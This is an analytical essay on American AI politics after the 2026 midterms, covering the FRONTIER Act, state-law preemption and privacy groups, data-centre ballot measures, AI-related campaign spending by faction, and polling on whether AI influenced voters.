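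Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, again with Trahan's support. It focuses on frontier developers and covers independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Its audit provisions go further than California's or New York's laws. But its sponsors still want uniform national standards in place of a "patchwork" of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of these proposals had become law when voters elected a new Congress in November.

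EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its argument is limited to presidents and agencies and leaves open what Congress may do. In 2022 EPIC supported a national privacy bill that would have overridden many state privacy laws, because it thought the national standard was strong enough. A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2, but it never reached a vote of the full House, partly because Californians didn't want to lose their own privacy law.

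The next attempt at a national privacy law failed in 2024. To win over Republican leaders, its sponsors cut a section on civil rights that dealt with discriminatory algorithms. Civil-rights groups withdrew their support, the leaders still objected, and the committee cancelled its vote. Privacy is one of Americans' most widely shared worries about technology, yet Congress hasn't passed a general law on personal data. An AI testing bill that relies on the popularity of privacy may therefore run into the same problems in Congress.

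### What the 2026 campaigns were about

Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. Neither privacy nor catastrophic risk is on that list.

Extinction risk and privacy both came up, but only marginally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, mention an advertisement in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. Privacy worries were linked to data centres. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that some people in his focus groups wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance or help companies collect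 more personal information.

Voters could act on that feeling directly on November 3, when 41 local ballot measures concerned data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of them, as voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that favoured them. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at the same Newsweek event that Republican and Democratic areas voted much alike.

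Voters could support these measures because of their electricity bills, water supply, jobs or privacy, so each measure worked rather like the Anti-Saloon League's single demand. The coalition agreed on where companies shouldn't build data centres, but the measures don't regulate the AI itself, for example by requiring companies to test models. They may still slow frontier AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But companies can build elsewhere, as the technology journalist Casey Newton pointed out after the election.

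### The money

Political committees concerned with AI had spent $72.3 million on independent campaigning by November 6, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*. Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million of it and industry groups $27.9 million. Gage splits the supporters of regulation into two factions, because they want different things:

| Faction | Main groups | Main sources of money | Record in the general election |
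|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| AI safety | Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | All four Democrats listed won; four of five Republicans lost |
| AI populists | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

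Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the last full quarter before the election, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The number of competitive races it lost depends a little on the definition of "competitive", since Hashim counts only the South Carolina Senate race, while Gage adds House seats in Montana and North Carolina.

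Wiener, one of Public First's winners, will enter Congress in January from a safely Democratic San Francisco district. Many of Leading the Future's backers despised him for SB 1047 and SB 53, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*.

The two factions that favour regulation are awkward allies, because Public First depends on money from Anthropic, a frontier developer, while Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI companies' money a political liability. Both can work to defeat a senator who is friendly to the industry, but they may find it harder to agree on a law that Anthropic would also have to obey.

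Gage also describes an "AI Ethics" faction, which has influence but spent nothing on the election. Privacy groups were silent partly because some, including EFF and EPIC, are charities, and American tax law bars charities from campaigning for or against candidates. An alliance with them could provide expertise, lawsuits and legislative testimony, but not election spending.

### Whether AI moved votes

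Hashim and colleagues report that under 0.5% of people named AI or data centres in a New York Times/Siena poll that let them name their own most important issue. AI got 3% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll and came last, at 1%, in Cygnal's post-election poll. Yet 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half.

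These results are compatible because a voter can have only one most important issue but any number of major factors. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds that people dislike data centres mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, so a voter angry about data centres might well tell a pollster that her top issue is the cost of living. But the exit poll probably exaggerates AI's effect, because pollsters named the issue instead of letting voters raise it.

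The results of the races are no better as evidence:

- *Defeated supporters of AI.* Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records that favoured the rapid spread of AI. This would mean something only if Republicans who kept their seats had such records less often, and Newsweek doesn't give that comparison.
- *The populists' perfect record.* The two groups targeted six and five candidates, which Gage counts as 11 out of 11. But Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so ten people lost, and nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from the other party.
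- *Public First's mixed record.* It backed candidates from both parties for the same reason, and the Democrats won while most of the Republicans lost. The candidates' party seems to have mattered much more than their position on AI.
- *Advertising.* Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races, according to a Semafor report quoted by Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*. Reason notes that Democrats who put data centres at the centre of their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. This may be because they were in harder races, or because their Republican opponents had turned against data centres too.

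Hashim concludes that AI decided some local races and ballot measures but not the national result, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The ballot measures are the strongest evidence, because people voted on data centres separately from the candidates. But the places that held them were not a random sample, since almost half were in Ohio and residents tend to organise such votes where they already dislike a project.

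The campaigns may still have influenced politicians, whether or not they changed voters' views. A member of Congress who watched Leading the Future lose has less reason to fear it. Anger about electricity bills could therefore help pass a frontier-risk law even if no voters changed their minds about frontier risk.

### A majority without an agreed bill

Democrats had 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats in WilmerHale's mid-November count, with one Senate seat undecided. They would need four or five Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027, with mandatory testing and a narrower override of state laws, and thinks Trump might sign it.

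*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that Democrats will unite behind one set of AI rules. Progressives want data-centre moratoriums and protection for workers. Other Democrats would start with disclosure rules like California's or limits on addictive features aimed at children, and still others want independent audits of frontier models. Some of the party's candidates ran on revising data privacy law. One party insider described "various tribes warring in the dark". Democrats could all campaign against Republicans' closeness to technology companies, but now they have to agree on specific legislation.

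Social media is the discouraging precedent. Public anger at the platforms grew after 2016, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation and left the matter mostly to judges and juries, as Newton argues in the column summarised by Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). People were angry about many things, including privacy, elections and children's mental health, and had no single demand that they would all vote on. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, thinks there is little time to avoid repeating this, because the best opportunity for AI legislation comes between the midterms and the next primaries.

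Congress may not connect privacy with frontier safety. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) sort lawmakers' planned inquiries under separate headings for AI companies, surveillance by immigration and security agencies, and platforms and privacy. The journalists chose these headings themselves, but congressional committees divide their work similarly.

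Privacy groups are most likely to affect a frontier AI bill through its preemption clause. If the clause overrides only state rules on testing and reporting for frontier models, EPIC would lose little that it has fought for. If it covers AI in general, it could remove state laws on chatbots, children's data and automated decisions. The privacy groups that helped defeat the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws would then have good reason to oppose the whole bill, including its testing rules.
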